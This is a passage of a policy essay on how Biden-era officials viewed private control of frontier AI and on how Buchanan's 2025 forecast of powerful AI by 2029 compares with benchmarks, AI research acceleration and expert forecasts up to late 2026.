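On 18 January 2025, two days before Biden's term ended, Axios published an interview with Sullivan. He said government and the AI companies would need "a new model of relationship" because of "the sheer capability in the hands of a private actor". He said the model might consist of regulation and some government support, or might involve "something more ambitious than that", and that some of the smartest people he knew were working on the answer. He thought the consequences of failure could be "dramatic, and dramatically negative", with lethal weapons in many more hands, widespread job losses and a flood of misinformation.

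The article's most striking lines are the journalists' own. They wrote that the AI race makes the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, "seem tiny", that the companies have the power of nation-states, and that AI could bring "God-like powers". They also summarised Sullivan's message as a warning that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe. That timeframe would be valuable evidence of when he expected powerful AI, but it doesn't appear in his quoted words. The comparison with atomic weapons, space and the internet is also a paraphrase, but a reliable one, because he had said much the same in October.

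In August 2025, Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that AI was the first technology he could think of that had such profound national security uses and that the government "really had very little to do with". He found this uncomfortable, and more so because predictions about the timing and extent of AI progress varied widely. In February 2026, he told PBS that the government had been in the driver's seat for earlier inventions and was now "very much in the passenger seat".

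The August remark goes too far. Sullivan himself had said in his speech to the officers that the Defense Department and other agencies funded a large share of AI research in the twentieth century. Although the government played a large part in the origins of AI, it had little to do with the expensive models of the 2020s.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons, space and the internet

Ben Buchanan made the same comparison in his interview with New York Times Opinion, and added radar, GPS, early microprocessors and large-scale aviation to the list. He acknowledged that private firms had done much of the inventing. But because the Defense Department was paying, the government learned how each technology worked and could influence its development, advantages it did not have with AI.

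| Technology | Who paid at first | Who held the secrets | Who could stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Federal government | Federal government | The president and Congress |
| Space flight | Federal government | The government and its contractors | Congress, by cutting the budget |
| Internet | Defense Department, then the National Science Foundation | Almost nobody, since researchers published the main protocols | The government until the mid-1990s, then no single body |
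| Frontier AI in January 2025 | Companies and their investors | The companies | Mainly the companies |

Nuclear weapons support the officials' argument best. A 1946 law made information about bomb design secret from the moment anyone produced it and gave the government ownership of the essential materials. Buchanan and Collins point out that the Manhattan Project would not have succeeded without DuPont, General Electric and Chrysler, but those firms worked to the government's orders. Space flight is similar. NASA dropped three planned Moon landings in 1970 when its budget shrank.

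The internet is a much weaker example for the argument. The Defense Department paid for the first network, but there was little to keep secret, and in 1995 the government handed control of the main American network to commercial operators.

AI is also not the first military technology to be developed privately. The Wright brothers paid for their aeroplane with profits from their bicycle business, and the US Army didn't buy one until 1909, six years after the first flight. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that AI was probably the first revolutionary technology since the railway to come almost entirely from the private sector, but the federal government gave the railways more than 130 million acres of land. The aeroplane's history suggests that private invention is tolerable if the government has time to catch up. Armies had more than a decade to learn about flight before the First World War, and aircraft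 were still fairly weak weapons when it began.

The claim that private companies outspent the government on AI is easier to defend. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. The private figure is 33 times as large, although including military research would narrow the gap. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* estimates that five technology companies were spending as much on data centres each year as a dozen Manhattan Projects would cost in today's dollars. Buchanan and Collins explain that only governments would pay for nuclear weapons and space flight because neither had an immediate commercial use, whereas AI companies quickly found paying customers. Modern AI also runs on cloud computing, which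 the private sector had already mastered.

The companies' secrets were probably easier to steal than the government's had been. Buchanan told Klein that guests at the right San Francisco house party would talk to some degree about the techniques behind a model, though they would not share the model itself. He had spent four years working in secure rooms where he couldn't take his phone, and he accepted that researchers would find such rules annoying. In March 2024 the Justice Department charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, alleging that he had transferred the company's AI chip designs to China.

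Private control also makes it harder to negotiate limits with China. In nuclear arms control, each government owned the weapons it promised to reduce, whereas a president who agreed to slow AI development would be making a promise on behalf of firms the government doesn't own. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, notes that American AI comes from many competing companies, so more people have to take part in any talks about its risks.

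### What the government could do by January 2025

By the time Biden left office, the government had three main ways to influence companies building frontier models in the United States. The companies had made voluntary commitments, they were required to report large training runs, and the government had offered to help them guard against spies.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the voluntary commitments in July 2023, and other companies joined later. They promised to have both employees and outsiders test new models before release, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect unreleased model weights. They also promised to develop ways to show users which content AI had produced. The main promises covered only models more powerful than those already available, and the companies meant to keep their promises until regulations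 on the same subjects came into force.

No law required the companies to do what they had promised. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so it might have sued a firm that openly broke its commitments. But officials could not have used the commitments to delay a model. The commitments' value depended on how much the companies cared about their reputations and feared stricter rules.

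*Executive Order 14110* (October 2023) made the reporting compulsory. The Mercatus Center, a research centre critical of the order, explains that Biden based it on the Defense Production Act. Anyone who wilfully refused to report could face a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. Companies had to report on models above the 10^26 threshold and disclose the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

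The order gave officials information about AI models but no power to block their release. A company whose tests showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon had to report the result but could still legally release the model. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

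Buchanan called the duty to share test results the closest the administration came to regulating the companies. He told Klein that the companies had not known about it in advance and that not all of them were thrilled. He was rebutting the claim that the leading laboratories had asked for regulation to keep out smaller rivals. In his experience, they rarely asked for particular policies, apart from help with electricity. They mostly told officials to get ready because AI was coming much sooner than the government thought.

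Biden used a separate power to make American cloud companies keep records on their foreign customers, including any who train large AI models. His message to Congress, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, bases this requirement on an existing national emergency over foreign hacking. The records could have helped officials find a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia, but the requirement gave them no power over American AI laboratories.

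The October 2024 memorandum told agencies to give AI developers timely information on cyberattacks and foreign spying. A president can order agencies to advise private companies, but the government needs a contract or other legal authority to make those companies follow the advice.

Trump rescinded the executive order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. This removed the legal basis for requiring companies to report training runs, clusters and test results, which had been the only compulsory measure. The companies' voluntary commitments did not depend on the order, and the memorandum, with its offers of government help, remained in force. The Defense Production Act was still law, and a later president could have used it to restore the reporting requirement.

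The government therefore had few ways to stop a dangerous training run inside the United States. It could restrict exports of chips and weights and refuse to buy a company's products, but neither step would necessarily stop a company that wanted to keep training at home. Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models didn't change this. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that the order creates no licensing requirement for developing or releasing a model.

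### From partnership to state control

Biden's officials were choosing among arrangements that gave the government different degrees of control. In the loosest, companies would cooperate voluntarily and the government would help them with energy, visas and security. A stricter version would make safety tests mandatory. Buchanan expected Trump's officials to face that choice within about two years. The government could also go further and direct a single national project or, at the extreme, own the laboratories.

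The investor Marc Andreessen has said that the Biden White House had already chosen something close to state control of AI. He and his business partner met senior staff in May 2024. By his account, the staff said that two or three large companies would run AI under direct government control, with no start-ups. He also recalled them saying that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reports that the meetings played a key role in his decision to endorse Trump.

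Buchanan met Andreessen once and remembered a conversation about start-ups and competition. When asked whether Andreessen's account matched his memory, he pointed to the executive order's long section on competition and to the government purchasing rules that encouraged agencies to use many AI suppliers. Sullivan told Axios that his conversation with Andreessen had a very different tone. Andreessen had urged him to think about the benefits of having the world run on American AI as well as the dangers, which Sullivan considered a fair point.

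The three men may be describing different conversations, and none has produced a transcript. An official may well have said something alarming to Andreessen, but the administration's public policy contradicted it. In July 2024 the administration reported that it did not yet have enough evidence to restrict open-weight models, which many start-ups depend on. A government planning to leave AI to two or three companies would have had good reason to restrict those models first. Buchanan did concede that the cost of training was pushing the industry towards large companies, whatever officials wanted.

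None of the officials is known to have proposed nationalising a laboratory, and there were strong practical reasons against it. The companies had the researchers, the data centres and access to investors' money, and many of the researchers could have resigned. A president would probably have needed a new law, because in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War.

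Buchanan and Collins rejected state control in favour of their proposed bargain with the companies, while Sullivan left the question open. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay republished by Kritik Bakis, Sullivan and Tal Feldman reserved a new Manhattan Project for World One, their most extreme scenario. Even then, the government would have to choose between one secure organisation and several competing laboratories, which might progress faster. If rivals could easily copy its work, a single national champion would add little security.

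Critics outside the administration also warned that a national project could provoke China. Fortune (2025) reports that Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety opposed a government-backed push for AGI and preferred deterrence and international cooperation. They argued that China might try to sabotage such a project if it believed the United States was about to gain a decisive weapon. That risk would remain even if the government ran the project well.

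### The government's slow use of AI

When the government paid for a technology, its officials learned about it. Because AI was built outside government, they missed that chance, and they could have made up for some of it by using commercial AI every day, but the White House largely failed to do so. Klein asked Buchanan whether the staff had at least asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to list options for helping displaced workers. Buchanan said they definitely hadn't, because the government first had to get past the obstacles to its own use of AI, and Klein called that "slightly damning".

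Nathan Labenz put a similar complaint to Sullivan on The Cognitive Revolution. He had heard that White House staff were running research queries on their home computers, then trying to remember the results at the office. Sullivan acknowledged the problem, which he blamed on the government's slow culture and the legal difficulties of using AI on classified systems. He thought it was "axiomatic" that officials had to use AI effectively to govern it effectively.

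Other parts of the government had begun working with AI companies. The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* traces Anthropic's classified work for the Defense Department to an agreement in the summer of 2024. Buchanan wanted the government to do much more of this, and told ChinaTalk that AI needed its own Hyman Rickover, the admiral who brought nuclear power into the US Navy. He also thought it reasonable for an intelligence agency to move more slowly than a start-up, since the agency's mistakes can kill people.

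These delays make the officials' complaint less persuasive, because private companies had not prevented the White House from buying a chatbot.

### The danger of concentrated power

A partnership between the state and a few AI companies could be more dangerous than private control alone. Klein raised the danger from the state with Buchanan, citing the economist Samuel Hammond's observation that many laws would be unbearable if the government could enforce them perfectly, as AI surveillance might one day allow. Bringing the companies closer to the security agencies could give that ability to a government that wanted to use it.

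Buchanan shared some of this discomfort. He said that people's ability to break some laws had helped societies revise them, and he didn't want to lose the human element in American justice. He relied on intelligence oversight and on the memorandum's list of things agencies must not do with AI. These were real protections, but a president can replace a memorandum, as Trump did in June 2026. Protections in an act of Congress would have been harder to remove.

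Leaving AI to the companies also has dangers. Segal argues that some technology firms now have influence comparable in some ways to a country's, and that they understand their models better than regulators do. Sullivan told PBS that the companies were a huge national asset, but that it was risky for a few people to control so much when their duty was to earn returns for shareholders. He wanted the government to manage that risk with humility and in partnership with the companies.

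Partnership, which was Sullivan's answer, can itself concentrate power. Strict security standards and classified contracts favor companies that can afford guards, lawyers and vetted staff. A government that depended on three laboratories for its intelligence work would also find them harder to regulate or break up. The administration partly addressed this by supporting competition, but Buchanan admitted that the economics of training worked against it.

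Private ownership of AI laboratories can also limit what the government does with AI. When Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons in late 2025 and early 2026, the company could refuse terms that a government laboratory would have had to accept. Segal reports that the Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk while the company's model was supporting military operations in Iran. People who mainly fear government surveillance will see the company's ability to refuse as a reason to keep the laboratories private. Sullivan could reply that a company shouldn't decide military policy either, and that Congress should settle such questions before a dispute begins.

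### What the concern reveals about expected dates

Private control of AI matters more if powerful AI is close, because Congress has less time to write laws and agencies have less time to hire experts. If it arrives in 2028 rather than 2045, the government will probably have to manage with powers much like those it had in January 2025. Sullivan's call for a new relationship with the companies therefore suggests that he thought the shorter timetable was possible, though not necessarily likely.

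The Biden administration did not ask Congress for the power to halt dangerous training. This is evidence against a widely shared forecast of AGI within a few years, since such a power would have been useful under almost any arrangement with the companies. Some people also cite the lack of more drastic action. In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, a forum discussion of the Klein interview, one commenter argues that a government that really expected AGI would have rushed to nationalise or ban the technology. This is weaker evidence, because people who expected AGI could easily disagree about whether to do either.

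The concern also makes sense without belief in AGI. SpaceX's control of Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukraine's army relies on, gave one company influence over a war, and officials worried about that too.

Private development also made it harder for officials to judge when powerful AI would arrive. In December 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, reported that the first atomic bomb should be ready around 1 August 1945, and the United States dropped it on Hiroshima on 6 August. Groves worked for the government and could see everything his scientists were doing, while Sullivan had to rely on company executives and outside experts, who disagreed with one another.

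## How the expectation compares with events since January 2025

Buchanan's forecast runs until Donald Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029. By early December 2026, 21 months had passed since his interview with Ezra Klein and a little over 25 remained, so it is too early to call the forecast right or wrong. So far, AI's abilities have developed much as he expected, but its effect on jobs is harder to see.

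### Three checks on the forecast

Buchanan expected very broad systems that would outdo people at some kinds of mental work, and agreed that they could replace people in at least key parts of cognitively demanding jobs. His words give three checks:

- **Breadth:** can one system do useful work in many fields?
- **Performance:** does it do better than people in some of them?
- **Replacement:** can it take over key parts of demanding jobs?

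A system could pass all three without being AGI, and Buchanan doubted that anyone would fully achieve AGI in four years. He agreed only that AI *could* replace people, so an employer's decision to keep its analysts because it is cautious isn't evidence against his view.

Others have described the forecast more loosely. Understanding AI, for example, summarised it as a belief that transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade, which extends the deadline by at least eleven months and describes the AI less precisely than he did.

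### Breadth across fields

The best current models work in a wide range of fields. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in testing before its release in November 2026, a single model helped engineers move software to new systems, designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and, in 30 hours, put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Companies choose their best results for a launch, so these examples show the range of the model's abilities but not how often it fails.

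The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence soon, but he says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He calls OpenAI's GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but "can't be my video editor". He has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive.

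Buchanan's forecast passes this check if "very broad" means that one model is useful in many fields, but not if the model has to handle everything that comes up in each field. The stricter reading is close to the full definition of AGI, which he set aside.

### Performance above people

AI has clearly passed the second check. The best example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem since 1859, which Levent Alpöge found with Claude and released on 20 November 2026 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is more than 250,000 pages long (Dupré, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, 2026). After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct on 21 November (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

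Alpöge guided the work over several months, so the proof doesn't show what Claude could have done alone. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium Prize problem, is better evidence of what AI can do with less expert guidance. Its agents took 88 hours. Mathematicians are arguing about who deserves credit for the method.

Proofs also leave out an important part of a mathematician's job. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of study. Patel accepts this but points out that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. That result is enough to meet Buchanan's forecast, which required AI to beat people at only some kinds of mental work. This was the least demanding of the three checks even in 2025,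 because computers had beaten people at chess since the 1990s. Meeting it is more impressive now that general-purpose models can do so.

### Replacement in demanding jobs

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. In October 2025 the best agent matched or beat the professional's work on 2.5 per cent of them. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 per cent.

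The index measures finished projects, each with a brief and a product that somebody can judge. An employee often has to work out what the brief should be, remember what went wrong last year and answer for mistakes. A client who gets acceptable work 41 per cent of the time still needs someone who can identify the unacceptable work.

Among demanding jobs, AI research has the most detailed evidence, though much of it comes from companies that sell AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents' success rate was 79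 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing code to run models for users.

These rates depend on which tasks researchers delegate. They would rise without any improvement in the models if researchers learned to hand over only the tasks that agents do well, and they would understate improvement if researchers began delegating harder tasks. OpenAI warned that the figures don't separate the two effects.

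A made-up example shows how much labour such rates might save. Suppose a team has 100 tasks of three hours each, checking an agent's work takes half an hour, and people redo every failure from scratch:

- With no agents, the team needs 300 hours.
- At 23 per cent success, it needs 50 hours for checking and 231 for the 77 failures, or 281 in total.
- At 46 per cent, it needs 50 hours for checking and 162 for the 54 failures, or 212 in total.

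Doubling the success rate raises the saving from 6 to 29 per cent of the team's time. That is a large share, but the team still needs people who can do the whole job.

OpenAI's staff seem to value agents at least that highly. Answering a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher would give up 40 per cent of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. The company still kept hiring, including for safety research.

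OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix failing experiments. Attendance fell as agents took over this work, and one team stopped holding the sessions. But people still set the priorities, agents did very little high-level planning, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to intervene at least once.

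Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports the most quoted number from the September report, that agents do three days' work for every one their human colleagues do. The number is easy to misread because OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, so an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless idea counts as a full day.

Outside the laboratories, Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) describes a shift from asking chatbots questions to delegating work to agents. National statistics don't yet show mass replacement of workers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (2026) reports that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the previous two years. If AI had replaced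 a large share of office workers without reducing output, productivity growth should have jumped.

The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that call-centre employment worldwide was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The fall coincided with the spread of chatbots, but call-centre work isn't what Klein meant by cognitively demanding jobs.

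Employment figures also miss the jobs that employers never advertise, and they lag behind what AI can do because firms take time to reorganise. They are a better test of Klein's warning about disruption than of Buchanan's claim about what AI could do. By Buchanan's standard, AI can probably already replace people in AI research, but the evidence for most other demanding jobs is still incomplete.

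### Sullivan's plateau scenario

The more sceptical experts mentioned in Jake Sullivan's October 2024 speech expected AI progress to level off or slow down. Developments over the following two years were strong evidence against that view. The rise in the Remote Labor Index alone is hard to reconcile with it.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Even at 1.1 times, progress would have sped up slightly instead of levelling off.

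METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the finding. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from METR's tests of public models and warned that these abilities were getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

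METR also tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research. If that is right, the process expected by the experts at the other end of Sullivan's spectrum, in which each advance helps produce the next, has begun. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that more computing power for experiments is also a likely cause. This dispute is about why progress sped up, so it does not support the expectation of a plateau.

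Rising AI revenue is compatible with both ends of Sullivan's spectrum, because even his sceptics expected people to find more uses for existing AI. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026.

The plateau scenario has matched events poorly so far, but that doesn't make preparing for it a mistake, because AI could still plateau in 2027 or 2028.

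### What forecasters expected in November 2026

| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, March 2025 | Very capable, broad AI that beats people at some mental work | 20 January 2029 | "Quite likely" |
| AI Futures Project | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | End of 2027 | 35–65 per cent |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Runaway progress that produces AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | Over 50 per cent |
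| Ege Erdil | The same event | Before 2029 | About 20 per cent |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | 50 per cent (his median) |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | None given |

Patel wrote on 13 November that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and will then make so much progress in a single year that it soon catches up with experts in every other field.

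In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed two people who disagree about that second step. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He thinks AI's remaining weaknesses will then disappear fairly quickly. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that better AI could keep making large gains from a fixed supply of computing power and data. He put the chance of such runaway progress over the next three years at 10 to 20 per cent.

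Tadepalli similarly objects that evidence of AI speeding up AI research doesn't show that the resulting AI will be good at everything else, because progress in other fields may depend on data that somebody has to collect there. Patel answers that improvements in AI tend to spread. Researchers invented the Transformer to translate text, and it also turned out to be good at generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding, and people now use them in many other fields. These precedents give his case some support, but none of them required an AI to learn a job that people mostly learn by doing it.

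Other positions fall between these. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance that an AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report. He advises readers to have a plan that works whether or not superintelligence arrives that year, which is close to Sullivan's approach.

Everyone else in the table forecasts something more extreme than Buchanan did. Full automation could take until about 2040, as Erdil expects, and Buchanan could still be right about 2029. The experts therefore disagree mostly about superintelligence, and their disagreement casts less doubt on his forecast than the dates suggest.

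### Whether the forecast was justified in 2024

A forecast can come true although the forecaster had poor reasons for it. Suppose a reader thinks it equally plausible that the evidence available in 2024 justified a 70 per cent chance of Buchanan's outcome or only a 30 per cent chance. If the outcome happens, the reader should now give the higher figure a probability of

0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3) = 70 per cent

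Success would therefore count in Buchanan's favour, but would leave a 30 per cent chance that he had been overconfident. One event can't show much more than that, so the quality of his reasons still matters.

The scaling laws were better evidence that AI would keep improving than that powerful AI would arrive when he expected. Much of the later progress came from reasoning models, so an official who predicted what AI could do in 2026 from the growth of training runs alone would have been right partly by luck.

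Somebody following AI closely could have made a stronger argument by the time Buchanan spoke to Klein. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, because four sources of progress would continue through 2028: larger training runs, reinforcement learning, more computing power for each answer, and software that lets models act as agents. All four have continued so far. However, Todd published this after Biden's officials had left office, and "a significant chance" is a weaker claim than "quite likely".

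Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of events. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, were among those who most underestimated AI progress, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders overestimated it only slightly, which weakens Gary Marcus's charge that they had fooled the government. But these scores didn't exist in 2024, when an official had good reason to discount a chief executive's prediction and trust a superforecaster's.

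By late 2024, it was reasonable for officials to expect two parts of the forecast, breadth and performance, because language models already worked in many fields and o1 had made a large jump in mathematics and science. They had much less evidence for the third part, replacement. A year later, the best agent could still complete only 2.5 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

### Whether the team held the belief

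AI's performance in 2026 is not evidence of what officials thought in 2024. The memorandum's cautious "may", Sullivan's speech and Buchanan's forecast to Klein would all have been the same even if AI had stalled or the best agents still failed at nearly all freelance projects.

The forecast's accuracy does not show how many officials shared it. The public evidence is good only for Buchanan, but readers who learn that the forecast is doing well may conclude that "the Biden team" saw this coming. If AI disappoints in 2027 and 2028, readers may instead underestimate how many officials shared the forecast, because those who privately agreed with Buchanan will have a reason to remember that they were only planning for a possibility.
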